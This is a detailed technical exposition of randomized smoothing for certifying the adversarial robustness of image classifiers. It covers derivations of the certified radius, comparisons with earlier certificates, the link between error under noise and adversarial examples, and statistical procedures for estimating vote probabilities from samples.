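This result is about what can be guaranteed from the information, and does not mean that the classifier in use changes its answer just beyond R. The proof chooses a classifier that fails on a given perturbation, whereas a real adversary has to attack a classifier that already exists. Even the worst-case classifier with two classes fails at R only when the adversary moves straight towards its boundary. At an angle of 60 degrees to that direction, the adversary must move 2R, and moving parallel to the boundary never changes the answer. For other classifiers, the true distance may be far longer in every direction. Cohen and colleagues construct classifiers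 whose smoothed versions give the same answer everywhere, although the radius certified by the formula can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

### Linear classifiers

The smoothed version of a two-class linear classifier does change its answer just beyond R. The classifier returns A where w·x + b is positive and B where it is negative. Here w contains one weight per pixel value, and b is a constant. The boundary is a plane at distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖ from x. This classifier is a good test of the formula because we can calculate that distance directly and need no proof to certify it.

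In a two-pixel example, the picture is x = (0.6, 0.6) and the classifier returns A where 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 is positive. At x this expression equals 3.2, and the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 3.2/5 = 0.64 away. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds 3ε₁ + 4ε₂ to the expression, and this sum is Gaussian with standard deviation 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The vote probability of A is therefore Φ(3.2/2.5) = Φ(1.28), or about 0.90. Using only this probability and σ, the formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, which is the true distance to the boundary.

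The same cancellation happens for all weights and noise levels. The vote probability is Φ of the true distance divided by σ, so applying Φ⁻¹ and multiplying by σ gives the distance back:

R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(|w·x + b|/(σ‖w‖))) = |w·x + b|/‖w‖.

Smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier's answers either. More than half of the cloud's probability always lies on the same side of the plane as its centre, so f and g agree everywhere off the boundary.

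The radius in this example is the same at every noise level. The vote rises to 99.5% with σ = 0.25 and falls to 74% with σ = 1, but the radius stays at 0.64. For a curved boundary, the noise level does affect the radius, because the vote then depends on parts of the boundary further away.

### A second derivation: how fast the vote can change

Cohen and colleagues derive the radius by comparing two Gaussian noise distributions whose centers are a fixed distance apart. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) reach the same radius in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by bounding how fast the vote can change as the input moves. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) independently prove the same bound by a different method in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*.

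Let h be any function that gives each point of the input space a value between 0 and 1. To describe a vote, h is 1 in the decision region of A and 0 elsewhere. Let ĥ(x) be the average of h over the noise cloud around x, which in this case is the vote probability of A. Both groups prove that

Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

A function whose rate of change is bounded like this is called Lipschitz. In the running example, Φ⁻¹ turns the vote of 0.9 into 1.28 and one half into 0. With σ = 0.5, the transformed vote can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it takes a distance of at least 0.64 to reach 0. With several classes, A's transformed vote falls at a rate of at most 1/σ and B's rises at a rate of at most 1/σ. The gap between them closes at a rate of at most 2/σ, which is why the general formula has a factor of one half.

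Salman and colleagues prove the limit by calculating the slope of ĥ. When the input moves in a direction u (a vector of length 1), the slope is

E[h(x + ε)(u·ε)]/σ²,

where E stands for the average over the noise. Points ahead of x have a positive u·ε and raise the slope, because the cloud is moving towards them. Points behind x lower it. Since h must average to p, the slope is greatest when h is 1 on the share p of the cloud that lies furthest ahead, and 0 on the rest. Any other h with the same average has some of its weight further back, and moving that weight forward would increase the slope. The steepest case is thus a half-space again, and its slope works out as φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the standard Gaussian density, the familiar bell curve.

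The function Φ⁻¹ has slope 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at p. By the chain rule, we multiply the two slopes, and the φ terms cancel to leave at most 1/σ. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the vote changes at a rate of at most 0.35 per unit of distance, and Φ⁻¹ multiplies this by 5.7, which gives at most 2. This bound holds at every point between x and x + δ, so the transformed vote changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ between them.

The Φ⁻¹ transformation lets the certified radius grow without limit as the vote approaches unanimity, because the limit on the vote's slope shrinks near 0 and 1. A bound with one fixed rate for the vote itself has to use the highest rate everywhere, although the vote can change that fast only near one half. Salman and colleagues also prove a bound of this simpler kind, with a rate of √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. It gives a radius of (σ/2)√(π/2)(p_A − p_B), which never exceeds 0.63σ even if the vote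 is unanimous. That rate is higher than necessary. The bell curve is never higher than 0.40, so the slope formula above allows a rate of 0.40/σ, which doubles the radius but still limits it to 1.25σ.

### Classifiers that output scores

Most neural networks give each class a confidence between 0 and 1, and a smoothed classifier can average these confidences instead of counting votes. The Lipschitz result also applies to these averages, since h may take any value between 0 and 1.

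Levine and colleagues prove that the shift bound also holds for scores between 0 and 1. They replace the score h(z) at each point with a coin that lands heads with probability h(z). Over the noise and the coin together, the probability of heads equals the average score. The coin is a classifier that answers partly at random, which the Neyman–Pearson argument allows, so the shift bound applies to the probability of heads and therefore to the average score. Scores on another fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, only need to be divided by the largest possible value first.

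Averaging scores and counting votes produce two different smoothed classifiers, and a radius certified for one does not apply to the other. If a two-class network gives class A a confidence of 0.6 on every noisy copy of every input, A gets every vote, but its average score of 0.6 certifies a radius of only 0.25σ. If another network gives A a confidence of 0.99 on 60% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest, A gets 60% of the votes, which certifies 0.25σ, while its average score is 0.79, which certifies 0.81σ.

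The result also applies to scores that are not shares of a single total. Levine and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it influenced the network's answer. An attacker can distort such a map without changing the label. If one pixel has an average importance of 0.9 and another has 0.7, the first stays higher under any perturbation shorter than (σ/2)(1.28 − 0.52), or 0.38σ. Unlike the vote shares of two classes, these values can add up to more than 1, because the worst-case half-spaces for different pixels may overlap.

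From many such comparisons, the researchers calculated how many of a map's most important pixels are certain to stay among the most important. On ImageNet, the ordinary averaged map gave guarantees too weak to use. The researchers got useful guarantees by setting the largest values on each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging.

### How much shorter the earlier certificates were

The two certificates from 2018 use the same noise and vote probabilities as the exact formula and differ from it only in how they bound the effect of the shift.

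Lecuyer and colleagues used the pairs (c, k) from the older definition of differential privacy. Applied in both directions, such a pair guarantees that A keeps at least (p_A − k)/c and B gets at most c·p_B + k. A stays ahead if

p_A > c²p_B + (1 + c)k.

They then needed to know which pairs the Gaussian noise satisfies. Writing c as e^β, they took a standard formula from privacy research, k = 1.25·exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²)), which holds only for β up to 1. Substituting it and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius in the form in which Cohen and colleagues restate it:

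R = the largest value of σβ/√(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^β)/(p_A − e^(2β)p_B))),

over all β between 0 and 1 for which p_A is greater than e^(2β)p_B. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice is a β of about 0.94, and the radius is 0.39σ.

Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence, which has one value for each order α. Between two Gaussian clouds with centres ‖δ‖ apart, it equals α‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Replacing each noisy picture by the label that f gives it can only reduce the divergence, so the votes before and after the shift differ by at most this much. Li and colleagues then calculated the smallest divergence that could change the winner. The votes are safe as long as the first number is below the second, which gives

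R = the largest value of σ√(−(2/α) ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)), where M = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)),

over all α greater than 1. M is a kind of average of the two vote probabilities that gives more weight to the smaller one. Anyone who wants to calculate this radius should take the formula from the original paper, because the appendix of Cohen and colleagues misprints the outer exponent as 1 − α.

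With p_B = 1 − p_A, the certificates compare as follows, in multiples of σ:

| Certificate | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | As p_A approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues, differential privacy | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues, Rényi divergence | 1.03 | 1.91 | no limit |
| Cohen and colleagues, exact | 1.28 | 2.33 | no limit |

In the running example, the same 90% vote certifies 0.20, 0.52 or 0.64. The restriction on β caps the first certificate, and this cap matters more than the difference at any single value of p_A. Cohen and colleagues used a noise level of 0.25 for their ImageNet result at radius 0.5. That radius requires a vote of about 97.7% under the exact formula and about 99.3% under the formula of Li and colleagues. The privacy formula cannot certify more than 0.14 at this noise level, however good the network is. To reach 0.5, it would need noise of at least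 0.88, which makes pictures much harder to recognise. Lecuyer and colleagues reported 60% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.1 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The short radius came from using a single pair (c, k), not from differential privacy itself. Lyu and colleagues avoided the loss by using the full trade-off function. Here f denotes this function, not the base classifier. Under a perturbation, class A still has probability at least f(1 − p_A), and any other class has probability at most 1 − f(p_B). The prediction cannot change as long as the first bound is at least as large as the second. Inserting the trade-off function for Gaussian noise and solving for the distance gives exactly (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

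The Rényi certificate also loses information because it uses only the divergence between the two Gaussian clouds. Many other pairs of distributions have the same divergence, and the bound has to hold for all of them, including some for which A would lose more votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) describes this loss in a later method by Dvijotham and colleagues, which limits several divergences at once. Each added divergence excludes some of the other pairs. The bound becomes exact once it includes every "hockey-stick" divergence, because this family gives the smallest valid k for each c, which is the same information as the trade-off curve. Hockey-stick divergences are hard to calculate for most kinds of noise, and Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise.

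## Using the error rate under noise to judge how near the decision boundary is

The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier g. The same noisy samples can also indicate how far an image is from the nearest input that the base classifier f misclassifies, but only under an assumption about the shape of f's decision regions.

The *error region* is the set of points where f gives the wrong label. Let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of a correctly classified picture x lands in it. (In the comparison with privacy, μ stood for a distance. Here it is an error rate.) Suppose the error region is a half-space at distance D from x. As with the linear classifiers above, D is then σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), which is the same as

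D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compares this formula with the behaviour of image networks. In its example, a linear classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 from the clean picture. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, a typical noisy copy is about 5.54 away. An adversary who knows the right direction therefore needs to move only one twenty-fourth as far as the noise does. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the boundary.

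*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that, for linear classifiers, the gap between random and deliberate changes grows in proportion to √d. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers.

### Why the noise lies in a thin shell

The noise has a typical length of σ√d because its squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates, each averaging σ². Large and small coordinates mostly offset one another, so the standard deviation of the length is only about σ/√2, however large d is. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture are between 5.3 and 5.8 away from it. The noise density is highest at x, but almost no noisy copies are near x because the volume at distance r grows as r^(d−1).

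The cloud therefore resembles the surface of a sphere with radius 5.54, but the noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Almost the whole surface is close to any given plane through the centre, and a plane that cuts off only 1% of the surface passes about 0.23 from the centre, or 4% of the radius. So a classifier can be right on 99% of very grainy copies and still have an error very close to the clean picture.

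Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw a pessimistic conclusion from this geometry. They prove that if the boundary is a plane at distance D, a random point from a ball of radius r around x falls beyond it with probability at most

½(1 − D²/r²)^(d/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as D, that is about one in ten million. They infer that methods that use random noise to detect attacks or certify robustness against them need a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

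The inference holds for noise of fixed total length, but Gaussian noise with a fixed σ gets longer as d increases. Substituting r = σ√d into the bound gives approximately ½exp(−D²/(2σ²)), which does not depend on d. At D = σ, the bound allows an error probability of up to 30%, and the true probability is 16%. Randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5 samples points about 28 away from a CIFAR-10 picture to certify a radius of around half a unit, so a boundary that close to the picture does affect the vote.

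### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Real error regions need not be half-spaces. A theorem from the 1970s gives a distance that holds for every shape, although it is measured from the noisy copies and not from x. Take any region E that contains a share p of the noise cloud around x, and enlarge it by adding every point within distance r of it. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses as its main tool, then gives

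P(x + ε is within r of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

Half-spaces achieve equality in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. According to *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012), Sudakov and Tsirelson proved the inequality first, and Borell proved it independently. The name comes from the older problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest possible curve, which is a circle. In the Gaussian version, the region must have a given probability instead of a given area, and the solution is a half-space.

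A one-dimensional example with σ = 1 shows why. A region with probability 10% could be the single tail beyond 1.28 or the two tails beyond ±1.645. Extending each region by 0.5 at every edge raises the probability to 21.8% for the single tail and 25.2% for the two tails, which gain more because they have two edges.

Setting the right-hand side to one half gives r = −σΦ⁻¹(p), the same expression as before. If f mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, at least half of all noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example, for any classifier with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, although the classifier labels nearly all of those copies correctly.

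The inequality holds for typical noisy copies but not for the clean picture x. Suppose f is wrong exactly at the points more than 5.71 away from x. About 1% of the noisy copies land there, so the half-space formula gives a distance of 0.23 from x to the nearest error, when the true distance is about 25 times that. A typical noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. The formula can also overestimate the distance, because the tiny ball of wrong answers described earlier can be arbitrarily close to x and still have almost no probability under noise.

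### The best case for noisy pictures and the worst case for the vote

The half-space was the worst region for the smoothed vote, and here it is the region that keeps errors furthest from the noisy copies. One chain of inequalities contains both facts. For an error region E with probability p at x and a perturbation δ,

P(x + δ + ε is in E) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ) ≤ P(x + ε is within ‖δ‖ of E).

The first inequality is the upper half of the shift bound, and the second is the isoperimetric inequality. The left-hand probability cannot exceed the right-hand one, because any noisy copy that adding δ moves into E was already within ‖δ‖ of E. The two theorems also show that the value for a half-space always falls between these two probabilities.

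In the running example, σ is 0.5, classes other than A get 10% of the vote, and we take δ to have length 0.25. If the error region is a half-space that δ points straight at, all three quantities are 22%. If it consists of two tails along δ, one ahead of x and one behind, they are 14%, 22% and 25%, respectively.

The two sides differ in what the adversary knows. On the left, the adversary chooses one perturbation δ before the noise is added and applies it to every noisy copy. On the right, the adversary sees each noisy copy and chooses a separate perturbation for it. This helps with two tails, because the adversary can move each copy towards the nearer one, but not with a half-space, where the best move is always straight towards the plane.

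The shift bound is an upper limit and the isoperimetric inequality a lower one, so −σΦ⁻¹(μ) has a different status for each distance (for μ below one half):

| Distance | Compared with −σΦ⁻¹(μ) | Assumption about f |
|---|---|---|
| From x to the nearest error of g | at least as long | none |
| From x to the nearest error of f | equal | the error region is a half-space |
| From a noisy copy to the nearest error of f (median) | at most as long | none |

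### The experiments of 2019

Ford and colleagues tested whether the middle row describes real networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies. The half-space formula predicts that the nearest error is 2.33 times that level away. They compared this prediction with the nearest error they could find by projected gradient descent, an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps while staying within an allowed distance.

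They tested five networks. Two had ordinary training, one on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Two more were trained on pictures with added noise of up to σ = 0.4, and the fifth was a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, meaning training on attacked pictures. For most pictures, the attack distance was close to the prediction. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise level and the attack distance, but noise training had more effect on the noise level and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted. Because an attack can miss the nearest error, the attack distances are upper bounds on the true distances.

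The researchers also tested the isoperimetric inequality directly. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture, attacked every copy, and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this median was close to the maximum that the inequality allows at the observed error rate, so errors could not be moved much farther from the noisy pictures without lowering that rate. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance mainly by lowering the error rate under noise.

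They also drew two-dimensional slices through the input space. Each of the two main slices passes through a clean picture, an error found with random noise and an error found by an attack. In both, the two errors belong to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. For these pictures, and for one more from the appendix, the formula compares with the attack as follows:

| Picture | σ | Noisy copies in error | Distance from the formula | Distance found |
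|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet panda, labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, appendix | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The paper prints 0.081 as the prediction for the first picture, which does not match its own formula. The panda case is less clear than the table suggests. An attack allowed to choose any wrong label reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. A half-space that close would contain 38% of the noisy copies, so either the network labels a large share of them "indri" or the indri region is shaped very differently from a half-space.

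For the appendix picture, the researchers averaged a large number of the errors they had found by adding noise. Each error was about 2.8 away from the clean picture, but the average was only 0.33 away and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that differ from one error to the next and keeps what they share, a push towards the boundary. If the errors had surrounded the clean picture, their average would have ended up back at that picture. The mislabelled average is probably better evidence for a half-space than the slices are.

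One exception was an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy under noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. It had apparently learned to round pixel values to black or white, which removes small changes but not large noise. Ford and colleagues still recommend noise as a quick check on new defences. They tested ImageNet defences that earlier attacks had already broken, and none did better under noise than an ordinary network.

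### Later measurements of the boundary

The boundary can look straight in a slice and still curve enough to make the estimate inaccurate. Suppose it bends away from x in each of the 3,071 directions along it, as a sphere of radius 150 would. The bend is hardly visible in a slice a few units wide, but noise moves a point in all those directions at once, and the small bends add up to a displacement of about ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures. At σ = 0.1 that is 0.10, nearly half of the 0.23 in the example. Bends in opposite directions cancel, so a strongly curved boundary can give the same error rate as a flat one.

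The choice of slice also matters. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows slices near a single picture in which the decision boundary ranges from flat to highly curved, depending on the two directions that define the slice.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundary in many dimensions rather than in slices. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, they found the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next. This counts against both the early idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets and the idea of a literal half-space. The boundaries must be curved, because moving parallel to a plane never crosses it, and even nine flat boundaries, one for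 each wrong class, could account for at most nine such directions.

The same measurements showed both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point, so the two probably partly cancel. The curvature was much stronger in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, even though the adversarially trained network fitted the half-space formula worst in the 2019 result. These findings are compatible because curvature at the nearest boundary point does not determine the boundary's shape several units away, where the noise lands.

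In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) use the flat-boundary approximation in reverse, calculating the error rate under noise from the distance to the boundaries instead of by sampling. They replace the network with a linear approximation at x and combine the boundaries with all the other classes, counting points beyond two boundaries only once. For a family of curved boundaries, they prove a bound on the approximation's error that grows with the noise level and the curvature, so the approximation is most reliable for weak noise.

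Sutton and colleagues provide another test, although they emphasise how often random noise fails to change the label. For networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes, they found a small successful attack on each picture and then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times its length. At least one of these changed the label for about 41% of the vulnerable test pictures. If the boundary were flat and at the attack's distance, 2,000 samples would almost never include one that changed the label. If one sample in 2,000 does, the half-space formula puts the nearest error at about 0.6 of the attack's length. So either the attack missed closer errors or the boundary bends towards the picture elsewhere.

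### Do errors under noise explain adversarial examples?

The title of the 2019 paper calls adversarial examples a "natural consequence" of errors in noise. This is a theorem for noisy pictures, but for clean pictures it rests on the observed agreement with the half-space formula. That agreement is within a factor of about two in the slices and worse for the panda's nearest error.

The claim also depends on measuring errors on noisy pictures rather than ordinary test pictures. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, linked adversarial examples to ordinary test error, but on an artificial task. Networks had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, yet an attack found errors at an average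 distance of 0.18 on a sphere of radius 1. An isoperimetric inequality for the sphere shows that any classifier with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points.

Photographs and digits do not fill their space so evenly. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of the pictures but is 6.59 from the average picture. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Low test error is therefore compatible with far greater robustness than that network had. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) found that the boundary moves closer to the pictures during ordinary training, even while test error is still falling.

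Other work shows that adversarial examples can exist without any ordinary errors. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) derives limits on robustness that depend only on how close the classes are. If a cat picture and a dog picture are 0.4 apart, an adversary allowed to move each by 0.2 can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can label it correctly in both cases. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that even untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples.

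The most direct evidence that ordinary and adversarial errors are connected comes from changing one and observing the other. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, a network's ordinary errors were mostly close to that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard. Its adversarial errors were almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the attack to pictures that the task itself could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining adversarial errors were also mostly close to the true boundary.

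## Estimating the vote probability from samples

So far the 0.9 in the running example has been an exact probability. Nobody can calculate it for a neural network, because f would have to label every possible noisy copy of the picture. Instead, the user runs f on a finite number of noisy copies and counts the answers. The count varies from one run to the next, so any label or radius based on it can be wrong. Cohen and colleagues give two procedures that keep the chance of error below a chosen failure probability α, which is 0.001 in most of their experiments. One returns only a label, and the other also returns a certified radius.

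### Predicting a label

To predict a label, the user only has to establish which class gets the most votes:

1. Add n independent noise vectors to x and run f on each noisy copy.
2. Take the two classes with the most votes, n_A and n_B.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if the two classes were equally probable, as in n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin.
4. Return the leading class if this probability is at most α, and abstain otherwise.

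The calculation in step 3 counts uneven splits in both directions because the user doesn't know which class leads until the votes are counted. If all votes go to two classes and α is 0.001, the leader needs 67 votes out of 100, 553 out of 1,000, or about 5,170 out of 10,000. Cohen and colleagues use a theorem from Hung and Fithian (2019) showing that comparing the top two counts is enough for any number of classes. The probability of returning a label other than g(x) is then at most α, though there is no limit on how often the procedure abstains.

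In the running example, 100 noisy copies are plenty, since A gets about 90 of them. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, classifying 100 copies of a picture took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of the pictures and returned the correct label for 65%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and was correct on 69%. The smoothed classifier therefore mislabels most of the pictures that needed more than 100 copies.

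### Certifying a radius

A radius requires a lower bound on p_A itself, and this takes many more votes:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and pick the class with the most votes as A.
2. Run f on a fresh batch of n copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes k for A.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

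The fresh batch matters because the class with the most votes in a batch often leads partly by chance, so its count there tends to overstate its probability. The first batch can be small because a wrong guess usually leads only to an abstention. If the guessed class has a true vote probability of at most one half, the lower bound on that probability exceeds one half with probability at most α.

Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. For k votes out of n, it is the value of p that solves

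P(a binomial count with n trials and probability p is at least k) = α.

The lower confidence bound on p is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistical software can compute directly. For any smaller p, a count of k or more would have probability below α.

Suppose the true vote probability is p. The bound can exceed p only if the count is so high that a count at least that high has probability at most α. The bound therefore exceeds p with probability at most α. This argument uses no approximation and holds for every n and p.

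If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies in the running example get the label A, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is 0.8904. Since Φ⁻¹(0.8904) is 1.229, the certified radius is 0.614, about 4% smaller than the 0.641 that an exact probability of 0.9 would give.

### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α applies to one run of the procedure on one input. It limits the chance, over the random noise, that the procedure returns a label and a radius when g gives a different answer somewhere within that radius. This error can occur only if the lower bound on p_A exceeds the true p_A. Otherwise the shift bound holds for every perturbation at once, so a single α covers all of them. The guarantee holds for any input x, including one chosen by an adversary, as long as the user draws the noise after x is chosen.

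The failure probability doesn't measure how often certified labels are incorrect or what share of issued certificates are false. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that a confidence interval guarantees nothing about an individual estimate once it has been made. Suppose the failure probability is 0.001 and only ten of 10,000 pictures have a class with a true majority under noise. In the worst case, the other 9,990 pictures produce about ten false certificates, about half of all those issued.

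Label prediction has its own failure probability. If someone certifies x and later predicts the label of a perturbed copy from 100 votes, the chance that the predicted label differs from the certified one is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Repeated certification also raises the error probability, which can reach almost 10α if a user certifies the same picture ten times and keeps the largest radius.

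A stricter α reduces the radius only slightly. In the running example, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 0.614 to 0.600.

### The ceiling on the radius

If all n copies get the label A, the probability of such a count is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ = α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), and the longest radius that n votes can certify is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on p_A of α^(1/n) ≈ 0.999931, which limits the certified radius to 3.81σ. No other deterministic method can give a higher lower bound from a unanimous vote. If p_A were just above α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would occur with probability greater than α, so a method that ruled out this value after such a vote would be wrong with probability greater than α.

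The next table shows how the radius depends on n at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound if 90% vote for A | Radius if 90% vote for A | Radius if all vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.899 | 0.64 | 2.17 |

With a 90% vote, the radius approaches 0.641 and there is little reason to go beyond 10,000 copies. With a unanimous vote it keeps growing, but ever more slowly. The votes can only show that the share against A is below about 6.9/n, and a Gaussian tail shrinks so fast that dividing this share by ten adds little distance. A ceiling of 3σ takes about 5,100 copies, 4σ takes 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. (Cohen and colleagues give a rougher figure of 100,000 for 4σ.)

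The ceiling explains why, in most published results, a plot of certified accuracy against the radius falls gradually and then drops straight to zero. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.95, and Cohen and colleagues report 25% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 1.91, and they report 29% at 1.5 and none at 2.0. Their summary table lists 19% at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5, but this must be a misprint, since their detailed results give that figure for σ = 1. The drop is due to the number of votes, not a weakness of the classifier, since even a classifier that returns A everywhere, and so withstands every perturbation, has the same ceiling.

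Voráček reduces the drop by randomising the bound. The ordinary bound never exceeds p_A when p_A is above α^(1/n), so its error rate there is zero, although α is allowed. The randomised version draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and, for a unanimous vote, solves W·pⁿ = α instead of pⁿ = α. Its error rate is exactly α for every p_A, and Voráček proves that no valid interval is tighter.

The gain is small for most pictures. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the ordinary bound gives a radius of 3.81σ, while half of all draws of W give more than 3.84σ and one in ten gives more than 3.91σ. When W is below α, no probability solves the equation and the procedure rules out every value of p_A, which would amount to an infinite radius. This keeps the long-run error rate correct but would be hard to defend as a statement about one particular picture.

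### Bounding the runner-up separately

The general formula, which uses p_B as well as p_A, gives a larger radius when several classes share the votes against A. It requires an upper bound on p_B as well as a lower bound on p_A, and both must hold simultaneously. The standard solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α among the bounds, since the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities.

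In the earlier example, A has 70% of the vote, B 20% and C 10%. If 10,000 fresh votes split in exactly these shares, the lower bound on A alone at α = 0.001 is 0.686, which certifies a radius of 0.48σ. Splitting α equally between a lower bound on A and an upper bound on B reduces A's bound only to 0.685. B's bound is 0.213, and the two together certify 0.64σ. When A gets all 10,000 votes, the bound on B adds no information, and splitting α reduces the radius from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

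Separate bounds therefore help when A's lead is modest and the remaining votes are spread over several classes, which is common at high noise levels. Voráček found that separate bounds raised the average certified radius of a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1 from 0.50 to 0.61.

Nobody knows beforehand which class is the runner-up, so the cautious solution is to bound the probabilities of all c classes, allowing each bound an error probability of α/c. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, that is one millionth per bound, and the radius for 10,000 unanimous votes falls to 2.99σ.

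*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) reduces this effect with a class-partitioning method, which uses the first small batch to sort the classes into a few groups. The leader and the runner-up each form a group, and all other classes start in a common pool. While the pool has more votes than the runner-up, the method moves the pool's largest class into its own group. If the first 100 votes are 60 for A, 15 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for various others, the pool starts with 25 votes. Moving C out leaves 15, no more than B has, so the method stops with four groups.

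The fresh batch then gives a lower bound on the probability of A and an upper bound on the probability of each other group, all at α/4. The highest upper bound is used as the bound on p_B. This bound also holds for the pooled classes, because none of them can have a higher probability than the pool as a whole.

In the ImageNet experiments, the method usually produced three to five groups. At high noise levels, separate bounds for all classes worked better than a bound on A alone, and the method did about as well as the separate bounds. At low noise levels, the bound on A alone worked better, and the method came close to it.

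Dividing α into only two parts, as Voráček does, seems sound as long as the votes used for the bounds do not also choose A. Suppose an earlier batch has already fixed A, and let B be the true runner-up. The rival with the most votes in the fresh batch has at least as many votes as B, so its upper bound is at least as high as the one B would get. The certificate can then fail only if the bound for A or the bound for B fails, however many classes there are. Voráček gives essentially this argument. Two bounds at α/2 are therefore enough, and they are slightly tighter than the three to five bounds of the partitioning method. Delattre and colleagues also object that the two-part division is an error, citing a counterexample in which the intervals for several classes do not all hold at once often enough, but a certificate doesn't need all those intervals.

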